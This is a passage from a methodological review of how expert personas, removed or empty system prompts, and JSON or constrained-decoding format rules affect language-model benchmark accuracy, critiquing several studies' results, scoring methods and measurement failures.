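Roles from the question's field scored 0.4 percentage points higher than roles from other fields. The study could detect such a small difference because it tested 162 roles on thousands of questions, but almost no user would notice it. Gender-neutral roles did slightly better than gendered ones, and telling the model that it was talking to someone in the role worked slightly better than telling it to take the role itself. Little of the variation in scores was explained by how common the role's name was or how closely the prompt resembled the question.

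Zheng and colleagues also looked for ways to pick a good role for each question. One program identified the question's field with 78% accuracy and used the role that had done best in that field. Another predicted the best role directly. Most of these strategies barely beat choosing a role at random, and for Qwen they did worse than random.

Using the answer key to pick the best role for each question did raise accuracy a lot. But with 162 attempts per question, a large gain would occur even if the roles revealed no hidden expertise. If each role had only a 2% chance of turning a wrong answer into a right one, independently of the others, at least one of the 162 would succeed 96% of the time.

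### Experts on 27 tasks

MMLU mainly tests knowledge, so a persona might still help with longer reasoning. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested this on 27 tasks with 21,575 questions, including GSM8K, competition math, logic puzzles and MMLU-Pro. They used nine open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 generations, and always included a control without a persona.

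A fixed expert persona, such as "You are an expert in biology" for biology questions, significantly raised accuracy on 2 to 9 of the 27 tasks, depending on the model, and significantly lowered it on at most 3. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce one or two significant results per model, so the results slightly favour expert personas. When Luz de Araujo and colleagues combined all models and tasks in one regression, the average gain from fixed experts was too small to distinguish from zero.

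Personas written for each question did better. Gemma-2-27B named an expert for the question at one of three levels of specialisation, such as history, ancient history or Minoan civilization. The two narrower levels gave significant average gains, and each step to a narrower field added about 0.8 points. These gains may come from the topic information in the persona rather than from the assigned identity. One of the narrow experts specialised in "properties of the ceiling function", which indicates the mathematics the question needs. A plain note with the same topic might work just as well, but the study did not include one as a control.

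The effect also depended on the subject. Expert personas helped or made no difference in history, but they hurt or made no difference in physics and engineering. If personas led to better reasoning, physics would be a natural place to see it.

### Profession profiles on Gemini 3.8 Flash

All of these personas were short, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. Kassis tested much longer personas on Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, a model from 2026. They come from Scientific Agents, a public collection of 503 profession profiles. A typical profile is about 2,500 words long. It opens with a sentence such as "You are an experienced bioinformatician" and then describes how people in that profession frame problems, which tools they use and which errors they watch for. If a bare job title fails because it contains too little information, these profiles should do better.

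Each question went to the model with the same user message and one of five system prompts:

- The baseline was "You are a helpful assistant."
- The one-sentence persona was the opening sentence of the matching profile.
- The general guide gave advice on scientific rigour, at about the length of a profile, without reference to any field.
- The mismatched profile was a complete profile of similar length from another domain. Geotechnical questions, for example, went to a poultry scientist.
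- The matched profile was the complete profile for the question's field or the nearest available one.

The general guide and the mismatched profile make this design useful. A long prompt might help because it is long or because it calls for careful work, and these two conditions would show whether either is the reason.

Kassis fixed the questions, the matching and the main comparisons before the main runs, and graded every answer using a set of written rules. The nine benchmarks cover graduate-level science and engineering (SuperGPQA), multiple-choice science from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), medicine, chemistry, general science, climate science and three tasks on laboratory protocols. Of 4,531 questions, 4,488 had a valid response under all five prompts after the program retried calls that had failed at the provider.

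| Benchmark | Baseline | One-sentence persona | General guide | Mismatched profile | Matched profile | Matched minus baseline (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGPQA | 71.4% | 71.7% | 72.7% | 72.2% | 72.2% | +0.8 (−0.6 to +2.1) |
| HLE, multiple choice | 42.1% | 43.9% | 44.2% | 42.9% | 41.3% | −0.8 (−3.1 to +1.7) |
| MedXpertQA | 66.8% | 65.2% | 67.5% | 65.8% | 64.5% | −2.2 (−4.5 to −0.3) |
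| ChemBench | 93.0% | 92.8% | 92.0% | 93.6% | 92.2% | −0.8 (−2.2 to +0.5) |
| SciKnowEval | 86.1% | 85.0% | 84.7% | 85.0% | 85.4% | −0.7 (−2.1 to +1.0) |
| ClimaQA | 82.4% | 81.2% | 81.2% | 82.6% | 83.3% | +0.9 (−0.9 to +2.7) |
| Protocol questions | 76.0% | 74.0% | 75.7% | 74.0% | 74.7% | −1.4 (−3.7 to +1.0) |
| Protocol errors | 70.2% | 72.4% | 70.9% | 69.7% | 68.9% | −1.3 (−4.8 to +2.3) |
| Protocol step order | 66.3% | 66.7% | 67.7% | 65.6% | 66.0% | −0.3 (−4.1 to +3.4) |
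| Average of the nine | 72.7% | 72.5% | 73.0% | 72.4% | 72.1% | −0.6 (−1.5 to +0.2) |

The averages for the five prompts lie within one point of each other. The matched profile has the lowest average, slightly below even that of the profile from the wrong field. The interval for the average difference runs from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 0.2. Only the drop on MedXpertQA has an interval that excludes zero, and it is no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

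On SuperGPQA, the baseline and the matched profile gave different results on 77 of 1,193 questions (6.5%), with 43 changes in favour of the profile and 34 against. Kassis also ran the baseline three times on 280 of the questions, and two runs differed on 7.4% of them on average. Switching to a 2,500-word profile therefore seems to have changed no more results than rerunning the baseline.

With a matched profile, the model wrote 1.5 to 2.3 times as many output tokens, and each successful call cost 2.2 to 4.5 times as much. In the repeated SuperGPQA runs, the median reasoning trace grew from about 600 tokens to more than 1,300, but accuracy did not improve. The general guide and the mismatched profile raised costs by similar amounts, so long instructions, rather than relevant expertise, caused the extra reasoning.

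Although Kassis works for K-Dense, the company that makes the profiles, the result is more credible because it counts against the company's own product. The larger limitation is that the test covers only one model at a low reasoning setting. Ku's results for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 are consistent with it, since combining a persona with a method changed their LSAT scores by at most 0.2 points. Neither study includes the strongest models of late 2026.

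### Why the profile did worse on problems with tools

The profile lowered accuracy much more in a second experiment. Kassis gave the model 60 problems from BioMysteryBench, which require it to analyse biological data files with software tools over many turns. The model attempted every problem three times with the baseline and three times with the bioinformatician profile. It solved 56.7% with the baseline and 46.7% with the profile, a drop of 10 points (95% interval 3.3 to 16.7).

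Each attempt was limited to 600,000 tokens and 35 minutes, and scored zero if it reached either limit without an answer. With the baseline, 61 of 180 attempts reached a limit, compared with 88 with the profile. The profile also led to 18 fewer successful attempts.

The software resends the system prompt every turn, so a long profile uses up the token limit faster. In the first run, attempts with the profile used about 346,000 tokens on average, compared with 258,000 for the baseline. Both took about 21 turns. A profile of typical length has roughly 4,800 tokens, so sending it 21 times adds about 100,000, which is enough to explain the whole difference.

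Among attempts in the first run that finished within the limits, the success rate was 87.9% with the profile and 87.8% without. The prompt affects which attempts finish, so the two groups contain different problems, and the similar rates don't prove that the reasoning was equally good. Attempts with the profile also reached the time limit more often (25 against 17), which the repeated text doesn't directly explain. Still, most of the drop seems to come from the budget, and it might shrink or disappear with a higher token limit or with software that doesn't count the repeated prompt.

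### Do personas damage knowledge retrieval?

Hu and colleagues make the stronger claim that personas improve tone, formatting and refusals of harmful requests, but damage the retrieval of facts learned in pretraining. They argue that recall suffers because a persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode. They tested models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from the 2024 and early 2025 generations, along with one larger mixture-of-experts model.

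Each of their personas came in three lengths. The shortest, such as "You are a mathematician.", had about 5 tokens, the middle version about 75 and the longest about 150. In the main MMLU comparison, accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with the shortest version and 66.3% with the longest. Longer personas lowered accuracy more, but the shortest version already caused 3.6 points of the 5.3-point drop.

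They then compared matched experts with the average over all twelve personas in the study, which served as a random persona.

| Model | No persona | Random persona | Matched persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 66.9% | 69.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 49.1% | 46.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 53.1% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 52.6% | 35.1% | 34.4% |

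Every model lost accuracy, and with about 14,000 questions these losses are too large to be chance. But the breakdown by subject makes it hard to attribute them to expert personas. Hu and colleagues wrote expert personas for only two of MMLU's four subject groups. For the other two, social sciences and "other", they used a general persona that describes a helpful assistant.

| Model and prompt | STEM | Humanities | Social sciences | Other |
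|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona in the matched condition | STEM expert | Humanities scholar | Helpful assistant | Helpful assistant |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no persona | 68.3% | 63.6% | 82.7% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, matched persona | 68.3% | 63.6% | 78.1% | 70.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no persona | 58.9% | 65.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, matched persona | 45.1% | 50.6% | 21.8% | 68.0% |

For Qwen, the two real expert personas did not lower accuracy, and the entire loss comes from the helpful assistant persona. According to the paper's text, expert personas lowered accuracy in all four groups, but this table contradicts that. Scores that agree to a tenth of a point over thousands of questions are also suspicious, because almost any change of prompt alters a few answers.

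Llama's 21.8% in social sciences is even stranger. Random guessing would average 25%, and over roughly 3,000 questions it would almost never score as low as 21.8%. A model that had only lost access to some facts would still do better than guessing. The persona text alone can't explain the score either, because Llama scored 68.0% on "other" with the same persona.

Hu and colleagues scored MMLU by letter probabilities, not written answers, which rules out the usual first explanations, a refusal or an unreadable answer. One possible explanation is that Llama gave the same letter the highest probability on nearly every question, so its score was the share of questions with that letter as the answer. Another is an error in the evaluation program. Either way, this is a measurement failure, and it accounts for more than half of Llama's total loss.

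The scoring method casts doubt on the other losses too. A persona may make the model more likely to open with a sentence than with a bare letter, which would distort the letter probabilities, as some of the templates in the study by Hua and colleagues probably did. The problem is worse for the two reasoning models, which normally work through a question before answering but could not do so here. A persona also replaces the default system prompt that some models have, and an empty system message alone lowered Llama's score to 64.0%.

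Other evidence also goes against a general loss of knowledge. Zheng and colleagues found that none of their 162 roles significantly affected Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU questions, although the model lost 2.7 points in this study. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which wrote out its answers, lost at most a point or two on average with a profile more than thirty times as long as the longest persona here.

Hu and colleagues support their claim with a second benchmark, MT-Bench, in which a judge scores open-ended answers from 1 to 10. Personas lowered the scores for math by 0.10, humanities by 0.20 and coding by 0.65, but raised them for reasoning by 0.40 and STEM by 0.60. Each category has only ten questions, and the scores have standard errors of several tenths, so the changes in math and humanities could easily be due to chance. The opposite effects on math and reasoning are also hard to explain, since both require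 logical steps.

The two reasoning models were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning their developer trained them on its outputs. On MT-Bench, every persona raised their scores in reasoning, coding and STEM, and a matched expert persona did no better than a random one. Hu and colleagues suggest that any long, structured text triggers the reasoning habits these models learned in training. That fits the longer traces from Gemini 3.8 Flash, where the wrong profession had nearly the same effect as the right one.

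The results support only the narrower claim that, in small models, a persona can lower scores based on letter probabilities, sometimes by a lot. They do not establish that a persona makes a model know less. An evaluator who uses that scoring method should leave personas out.

### Names, colours and unstable rankings

Some persona details are irrelevant to the task, so any effect they have is a fault. Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave their nine models one of twelve names ("Your name is…") or one of six favourite colours ("Your favorite color is…"). For each task, they compared the worst result in each group with the control. Depending on the model, the worst name or colour significantly lowered accuracy on 14% to 59% of tasks, and the largest drops were almost 30 points.

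The result for the worst of twelve names overstates the effect of a typical name, just as the gap between the best and worst formats overstates the effect of a typical format change. Names and colours do seem to cause some harm, though, because they also lowered accuracy on average in the regression over all models and tasks. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues tried telling the models that irrelevant attributes should not affect their answers. They also tried having each model answer without a persona and then revise the answer in character. Both methods made the smaller models worse but reduced the damage from irrelevant details in the two models with at least 70 billion parameters.

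Part of any persona effect could come simply from changing the prompt's wording. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, controlled for this by comparing 162 personas with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". Results varied more across the personas than across the paraphrases for all seven models and all five datasets. So the identity in the prompt matters to some extent, at least in models of that generation, but this doesn't make it possible to predict which identity will help.

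In *Persona Non Grata*, Guerra-Solano and Li (2026) show that a ranking of personas from one experimental setting may not hold in another reasonable one. They gave 41 personas about 5,000 multiple-choice questions under 48 settings, which combined four wordings of the persona, four of the task and three temperatures. The five models were again small open ones, from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. For each model, the best and worst personas in a stable setting were different from those in an unstable one.

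Task wording caused more of this instability than persona wording or temperature did. With the same persona, accuracy differed between two randomly chosen settings by 1.0 point for Qwen2.5-7B and 6.6 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Results were least stable on math and commonsense questions.

Guerra-Solano and Li also measured whether a persona gets the same questions right in every setting. If $C_s$ is the set of questions that the persona answers correctly in setting $s$, the instability is

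$$I_Q = 1 - \frac{\left|\bigcap_s C_s\right|}{\left|\bigcup_s C_s\right|},$$

averaged over personas. The fraction is the number of questions it got right in all 48 settings divided by the number it got right in at least one. For Qwen2.5-14B, $I_Q$ was 53%, and for Llama-3.2-1B it was 99.96%. These numbers look alarming, but 48 settings make a very strict test. A model with an independent 95% chance of answering a question correctly in each setting would get it right in all of them less than 9% of the time.

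A persona can also lower a score by breaking the answer format. In Doudkin (2025), *LLMs on Drugs*, GPT-5-mini answered 100 ARC-Challenge questions after a prompt that described it as sober or as under the influence of a drug. Accuracy was 45% with the sober prompt and 10% with the drunk one. But 21 of the sober responses and 60 of the drunk ones contained no answer letter, and Doudkin reports that many of these had begun with sound reasoning. The limit of 300 tokens probably cut some of them off. Even the sober score is far below the 90% that the much smaller Gemma-2 reached on this benchmark in tests by Hua and colleagues. The results are therefore very little evidence about reasoning and mostly show the effect of a tight token limit.

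### Roles of low ability

In *When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus*, Sarapat, Ruangtanusak and colleagues (2026) tested whether a persona controls how much knowledge a model uses. If it does, the prompt "You are a kindergartener" should lower the model's score. The researchers tested three small reasoning models from 2025 and 2026 on 1,568 multiple-choice exam questions they had collected at four levels, from elementary school to A-level, the British school-leaving exam. The prompts assigned the models six roles, from kindergartener to university teacher.

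Naming the role barely changed the scores. Averaged over the six roles, Qwen3.5-4B scored 91.5%, compared with 91.6% without a role, and the other two models lost 0.6 points each. The models often sounded like the character but still solved problems far beyond the character's ability.

Sarapat and colleagues then tried stronger instructions. The table shows accuracy on questions above the role's level, so a model that plays the role well should score low.

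| Prompt | Gemma-4-E4B | Qwen3.5-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role only | 84.4% | 89.8% | 81.1% |
| Rule against knowledge beyond the role | 51.9% | 65.1% | 80.5% |
| Instruction to reply "idk" beyond the role | 37.2% | 43.4% | 80.2% |
| Rules plus a ready-made start to the response | 49.8% | 52.7% | 24.9% |

Explicit limits worked on Gemma and Qwen but not on OLMo. OLMo changed only when the evaluators began its response for it, with a reminder of the role's abilities. That also lowered its accuracy from 88% to 51% on questions the character should have been able to answer. A model that replies "idk" on request is declining to answer rather than reasoning like a child.

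Older models behaved differently. In tests by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, the largest Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models often did worse with less educated personas, and "uneducated" lowered accuracy more than any other persona. The newer models work through each question in a reasoning trace, which may keep the persona from affecting the answer. But they are also smaller and were tested on different questions, so the cause of the difference is uncertain.

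These results make it less likely that an expert persona greatly improves the performance of current models, but they don't rule it out. A model could ignore a role that would lower its accuracy and still benefit from one that makes it more careful.

### Could faulty answer keys hide an expert's advantage?

According to Kassis, a 2025 study by Basil and colleagues found no consistent benefit from expert personas for six models on GPQA Diamond and part of MMLU-Pro. However, some answers in the GPQA key may be wrong. If a persona led a model to the true answer on such a question, the model would be marked wrong, so results like this could miss a real gain.

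A small number of wrong keys can't hide much unless the gain is concentrated on exactly those questions. Suppose a share $e$ of the keys is wrong, and the persona turns a share $g$ of all answers from wrong to right, spread evenly over the questions. Where the key is correct, each such change earns a mark. Where it is wrong, the change earns nothing, and it loses a mark if the earlier answer was the one in the key. With three wrong options to choose from, that happens about a third of the time. The measured gain is then

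$$g(1-e) - \frac{ge}{3} = g\left(1 - \frac{4e}{3}\right).$$

With 5% of the answer keys wrong, a real gain of 3 points would appear as 2.8, and still as 2.7 if every earlier answer on the faulty questions had matched the key. The objection therefore holds only if expert personas help mainly on the questions with wrong keys. That could be true, since expertise may matter most on questions that their own authors got wrong, but it needs evidence.

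A few disputed questions can't provide that evidence. The best model's answers already match the GPQA Diamond key on all but about seven questions, so there are few candidates to examine. If a reviewer looks only at questions where the expert persona disagreed with the key, every correction will favour the persona, and the reviewer will never see cases where the model gave the true answer only without the persona. Five corrections in the persona's favour would add 2.5 points to its score, but if the model had given the same five answers without a persona, both scores would rise equally and the difference between them would stay the same.

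A fair review would cover every question on which the two prompts led to different answers, including those where both were marked wrong. The reviewers would have to decide the correct answer without knowing which prompt had produced which response. The objection also applies only to benchmarks with doubtful answer keys, so it can't easily explain why expert profiles failed to help on nine other benchmarks with separate keys.

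## Experiments that remove the system prompt

A persona experiment needs a control without the persona, which researchers often call "no system prompt". That label can refer to at least four different inputs. Some contain system text that the evaluator didn't write, and others lack the instruction that makes the answer readable.

### Four inputs called "no prompt"

| Case | What the evaluator does | What the model receives |
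|---|---|---|
| Omitted system field | Sends only a user message | The question, after the default system prompt if there is one |
| Empty system message | Sends a system message with no text in it | The question, usually without the default text |
| No system role | Uses a model whose template has no place for system text | The question, with any general instructions in the user message |
| No answer instructions | Leaves out the sentence that sets the form of the answer | The question, with nothing about how to answer it |

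Qwen2.5 shows why the first two cases differ. When the system field is omitted, the model's template inserts "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." An empty system message overrides that text. Hu and colleagues kept the default in their no-persona control, so Qwen already had a name and a role in that condition.

Munkhbat, Ho and colleagues (2025) found in *Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models* that Llama's template automatically adds two lines, "Cutting Knowledge Date: December 2023" and "Today Date: 23 July 2024". They supplied their own system prompt but still had to edit the template to remove the lines. So the template apparently adds them whatever the evaluator writes, even if the system message is empty.

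Munkhbat and colleagues put their instructions in the user message for models without a system role. DeepSeek-R1's template nearly lacks one too. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025), who studied how reliably models obey system prompts, found that the template places the system text at the start of the conversation with no marker to set it apart.

Removing the system prompt also removes any answer instructions it contains, and the score can then drop sharply for reasons unrelated to reasoning. The model still receives the instructions if the evaluator put them in the user message.

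### Default text against an empty message

Hu and colleagues compared the default condition with an empty system message on MMLU. They report no confidence intervals but state that standard errors are below 0.5% because the benchmark has 14,042 questions. The last column below is a rough calculation that treats the two scores as independent samples of that size.

| Model | Default | Empty | Change in points | Rough 95% interval |
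|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 71.3% | −0.4 | −1.5 to +0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 64.0% | −4.4 | −5.5 to −3.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 53.1% | 51.0% | −2.1 | −3.3 to −0.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 52.6% | 51.5% | −1.1 | −2.3 to +0.1 |

These intervals are probably too wide, because both conditions used the same questions. If only 5% of Qwen's answers had changed between right and wrong, the interval would be about ±0.4 points, and Qwen's loss would be borderline significant. The correct intervals depend on how many questions each model got right in only one condition, but the paper reports only accuracies.

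Llama's loss is too large to be chance, but its cause is unclear. If the template adds the date lines in both conditions and has no other default text, the two inputs should be identical. Hu and colleagues describe Llama's default as a "safety-focused" system prompt, which doesn't match the date lines that Munkhbat and colleagues found. The same problem arises with the R1 models. Their template adds no markers around system text, so an empty message should change nothing unless it overrides a default. Hu and colleagues list both R1 models as having a default, but quote the default text only for Qwen2.5.

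Random sampling can't explain a gap between identical inputs, because the scorer compared letter probabilities instead of sampling answers. The two runs may have differed in some other way. For example, if one run used the chat template and the other sent plain text, the gap would measure the effect of the template. Without the exact strings each model received, the Llama and R1 results are weak evidence about default system prompts. Qwen's gap is easier to interpret because the default text is known, but it is also the smallest of the four.

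Removing the system prompt had mixed effects on written answers. On MT-Bench, Qwen averaged 7.56 out of 10 with and without it, and Llama fell only from 7.23 to 7.19, but the two R1 models lost about 0.4 points each. The largest drop in a single category was in math for the Qwen-based R1 model, from 8.25 to 6.55. That drop is about twice its standard error, but one or two differences of that size would be likely by chance among 32 comparisons (four models in eight categories).

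### When the system prompt holds the answer instructions

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Before settling on their prompts, they tested Phi-3.5-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, on Civil Comments, a benchmark for classifying online comments as toxic or not. They varied the number of solved examples (zero, two or four) and whether they included a system prompt instructing the model to respond only with "True" or "False".

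Nearly every response was readable with the system prompt, even without examples, but almost none were when both were missing. Adding examples without the system prompt made many more responses readable, though still fewer than the system prompt did.

It would be wrong to read this as a loss of reasoning. If $c$ is the share of responses that the parser can read and $a$ is the accuracy among those, then

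$$\text{score} = c \times a.$$

A model that judges 90% of comments correctly but writes only 2% of its answers in a readable form scores 1.8%. The system prompt in this test contained the answer instruction, so removing it directly lowered $c$, the share of readable answers. The study's usual five-token limit for multiple-choice responses makes this worse, since a response that opens with "This comment is rude because" is cut off before the verdict. With so few readable responses, it is impossible to tell whether $a$, the accuracy of the judgments, also changed.

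The examples, half labelled True and half False, moved the model's answers towards an even split, although 89.2% of the real comments are False. An evaluator who replaces a missing system prompt with examples may therefore fix the format but bias the answers.

Format problems can also change model rankings. Desai and colleagues compared their rankings with those from HELM, an older benchmark collection, on eight tests that required an exact match to a short written answer. The three models that appeared in both rankings were ordered differently on four of the tests. They concluded that scores on those four reflected compliance with the format rather than ability, and left them out of their analysis.

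A system prompt can affect reasoning when it controls how much of its working the model writes out. In the same study, the system prompt for GSM8K asked for a short step-by-step solution, while the one for MATH asked for only the final answer. Removing the GSM8K prompt might lower accuracy, and removing the MATH prompt might raise it by letting the model write out its steps.

Munkhbat and colleagues measured how large such effects can be by giving five small models GSM8K problems, first with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and then with one that required as few words as possible. The table shows accuracy and average response length.

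| Model | Step-by-step prompt | Fewest-words prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 77.3%, 220 tokens | 35.0%, 50 tokens |
| Gemma-2-2B | 65.4%, 200 tokens | 29.8%, 50 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.4%, 301 tokens | 14.5%, 8 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 82.8%, 306 tokens | 81.2%, 297 tokens |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 80.4%, 182 tokens | 80.7%, 177 tokens |

The three general models shortened their working as instructed and lost more than half of their accuracy, while the two math models wrote almost as much as before and lost very little. So the prompt's wording affected accuracy only where it shortened the working. Removing a line like "You are a helpful assistant", which doesn't mention working or format, should therefore have little effect on a reasoning score.

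### Instruction following is a different outcome

Some experiments find large effects from removing a system prompt, but they measure whether the model follows instructions, not whether it solves problems. *One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested models in long conversations where a simulated user keeps changing requirements such as a word limit, a forbidden keyword or an output format. A conversation ends after three failed turns in a row. The system prompt normally describes the task, and the researchers removed it for 50 conversations.

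| Model | Turns fully correct, with system prompt | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.5% | 52.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46.3% | 43.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.7% | 37.5% |

Gemini's conversations also became shorter, from an average of 15.6 turns to 11.0. The changes for the other two models could easily be noise, since DeepSeek's score in the main experiment ranged from 40.5% to 45.2% depending on how many conversations Jia and colleagues counted. Even Gemini's larger drop doesn't imply that it would get fewer physics questions right, because a model can reason correctly and still break a rule about capital letters.

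Compliance is also fragile when the system prompt stays the same. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-5 satisfied 95.9% of the prompts in IFEval, a test of simple format rules. When it had to pass ten closely related versions of each prompt, the score fell to about 78%. (If its failures were independent, it would have been about 66%, so they cluster on certain prompts.)

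Mu and colleagues moved IFEval's rules from the user message to the system message and found that a model that followed them well in one place did not always do so in the other. Moving answer instructions into the user message to make up for a missing system prompt may therefore change how strictly a model follows them, even if the wording stays the same.

### Changes inside the model

Even when two prompts lead to the same score, the model may process the question differently. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) looked for such differences in the activations, the numbers that each layer of a model computes for each token. They ran 17 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 100 questions, using 20 system prompts, one of them empty.

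For each layer, let $X$ hold the activations without a prompt and $Y$ those with one, with a row for each token and every column shifted to average zero. The study compares them with a measure called centered kernel alignment:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is 1 if the tokens keep the same arrangement relative to one another, even if the whole arrangement rotates or changes scale. It falls towards 0 as the arrangements diverge. Usama and Chang count a layer as changed if its average CKA is below 0.95. If 8 of a model's 32 layers fall below that threshold, the prompt has changed 25% of the layers. The table gives averages for the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters.

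| Type of system prompt | Example | Layers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Character or role | "You are a Shakespearean actor. Respond in iambic pentameter." | 50.3% |
| Output format | "Respond only in bullet points. Never use paragraphs." | 44.5% |
| Subject expert | "You are a physics professor at MIT." | 26.2% |
| Safety | "Always prioritize user safety. If unsure, err on the side of caution." | 7.3% |
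| Minimal | "You are a helpful assistant." | 4.9% |

The study labels the top row "persona", but most of those prompts also dictate a style or a form of output. The expert personas people use on benchmarks are closer to the third row, where results varied widely between models. The minimal prompts changed very little, which fits the 0.4-point difference between Qwen's default text and an empty message. It is unclear whether the condition without a prompt omitted the system field or sent an empty message. For Qwen, omitting the field would have put the default text into the baseline.

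To check that the changed layers affect the output, Usama and Chang inserted activations from the run without a system prompt into the run with one. They did this at the five most changed layers and, for comparison, at the five least changed. The most changed layers had the larger effect in 16 of the 17 models, measured by the share of output lines that looked like code on ten programming requests. Their other measure of behaviour was the overlap in wording between responses, and they did not score answers as right or wrong.

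A system prompt can change a model's activations without changing its answer, because greedy decoding picks whichever token has the highest logit. If the logit for "A" is 3 higher than the logit for "B", and those are the only two options, A has a probability of about 95%. A new system prompt that cuts the lead to 2 lowers that probability to 88%, but the model still picks A. Other changes to the activations may affect only the tone, so a model can choose the same option as a Shakespearean actor and as a plain assistant, but in very different words.

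If answer A leads by only 0.1, a tiny shift can reverse the choice. CKA detects tiny shifts poorly because it falls roughly with the square of their size. A minimal prompt can therefore change the answers to a few close questions even when nearly every layer looks unchanged by CKA.

### Reasoning models and recent frontier models

Reasoning models differ in how closely they follow system prompts. Mu and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3-mini followed them much better than GPT-4o did, while DeepSeek-R1 did worse on every test than an 8-billion-parameter Llama model they had trained to follow system prompts. Removing the same system prompt could therefore affect one reasoning model while hardly affecting another.

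The experiments don't show whether an empty system message would change the accuracy of newer frontier models. Jia and colleagues removed a system prompt from Gemini 3 Pro, but that prompt described the task, and they measured how well the model followed rules rather than its accuracy. Kassis tested Gemini 3.8 Flash on science questions, but the baseline was the line "You are a helpful assistant", not an empty message. Hu and colleagues compared four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are too small to show how a frontier model would respond.

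## Experiments that ask for or enforce a structured answer

Software that processes a model's answers usually needs them in a fixed layout such as JSON. A format rule affects the response more directly than a persona or a default system prompt does, because it limits what the model may write, including its reasoning steps. Researchers measure the effect by comparing accuracy on structured answers with accuracy on free-form ones. Their estimates for structured answers range from a loss of more than 60 points to a gain of more than 10, and the researchers disagree about the cause.

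### How constrained decoding works

JSON stores information in named fields inside braces. A model could answer the earlier question about two quantum states like this:

```
{"reasoning": "The uncertainty is about 7e-7 eV. Only A is larger.", "answer": "A"}
```

A schema lists the fields and the type of value each may hold. If the evaluator only describes the schema in the prompt, the model can still ignore it, for example by writing a sentence before the first brace. Constrained decoding makes that impossible. At each step, software works out which tokens could continue a valid response and sets the probability of all others to zero:

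$$p_C(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\,\mathbf{1}[x_t \text{ is allowed}]}{Z_t}$$

Here $x_t$ is the next token, $x_{<t}$ is the text so far, $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 for an allowed token and 0 for any other, and $Z_t$ is the total probability of the allowed tokens. Suppose the model has just written the opening quotation mark of the answer, and "The" has a probability of 60%, "A" 30% and "B" 10%. If the schema allows only the four option letters, $Z_t$ is 0.4, so "A" rises to 75% and "B" to 25%.

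The software checks only whether the next token is allowed, not how that token limits the rest of the answer. If the schema requires a whole number and the model starts to write 0.5, the software accepts the "0" and blocks the decimal point, so the answer becomes 0. Some methods weigh complete responses instead, but Lee and colleagues note that doing this exactly takes too much computation.

A structured answer can therefore lower accuracy in two ways. The request may change how the model reasons, and the blocking may push it into text it would not have chosen. If $A$ is accuracy, then

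$$\text{format cost} = (A_{\text{free}} - A_{\text{requested}}) + (A_{\text{requested}} - A_{\text{enforced}}).$$

The first bracket is the drop in score from asking for a structured answer, and the second is the further drop from enforcing one. The second bracket isolates the effect of enforcement only if the prompt stays the same when enforcement is switched on, and the prompt changed in the best-known early experiment.

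### The dispute over JSON mode

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, tested five models on GSM8K and two other reasoning tasks, Last Letter (joining the last letters of four names) and Shuffled Objects (tracking a series of swaps). They obtained structured answers in three ways: by asking for a format in the prompt, by switching on JSON mode (a provider's setting that makes the output valid JSON), and by having the model answer in prose and then convert its answer. JSON mode was usually the least accurate, followed by asking for a format in the prompt, and conversion was about as accurate as plain prose.

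They also used GSM8K to compare a loose request ("Reply your answer in JSON format") with one that specified the fields. The table gives averages over several prompts, and its last column shows the share of JSON responses that the parser could not read.

| Model | Free text | JSON, no schema | JSON with schema | Parsing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.7% | 89.2% | 0.03% |
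| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% | 87.0% | 23.4% | 60.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0% | 74.7% | 49.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.1% | 64.7% | 48.9% | 22.8% |

The parsing errors must come from the condition with a schema, since Haiku could not have scored 87% with 60% of its responses unreadable. They could explain nearly all of Haiku's 63-point loss and most of Llama's. Tam and colleagues concluded that parsing errors were not the main cause of the accuracy lost to format restrictions, which holds for GPT-3.5 but not for these two models.

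On Last Letter, every GPT-3.5 response in JSON mode put the "answer" field before the "reason" field. The model therefore gave its answer before writing any reasoning, so its low score isn't evidence that JSON syntax itself interferes with reasoning.

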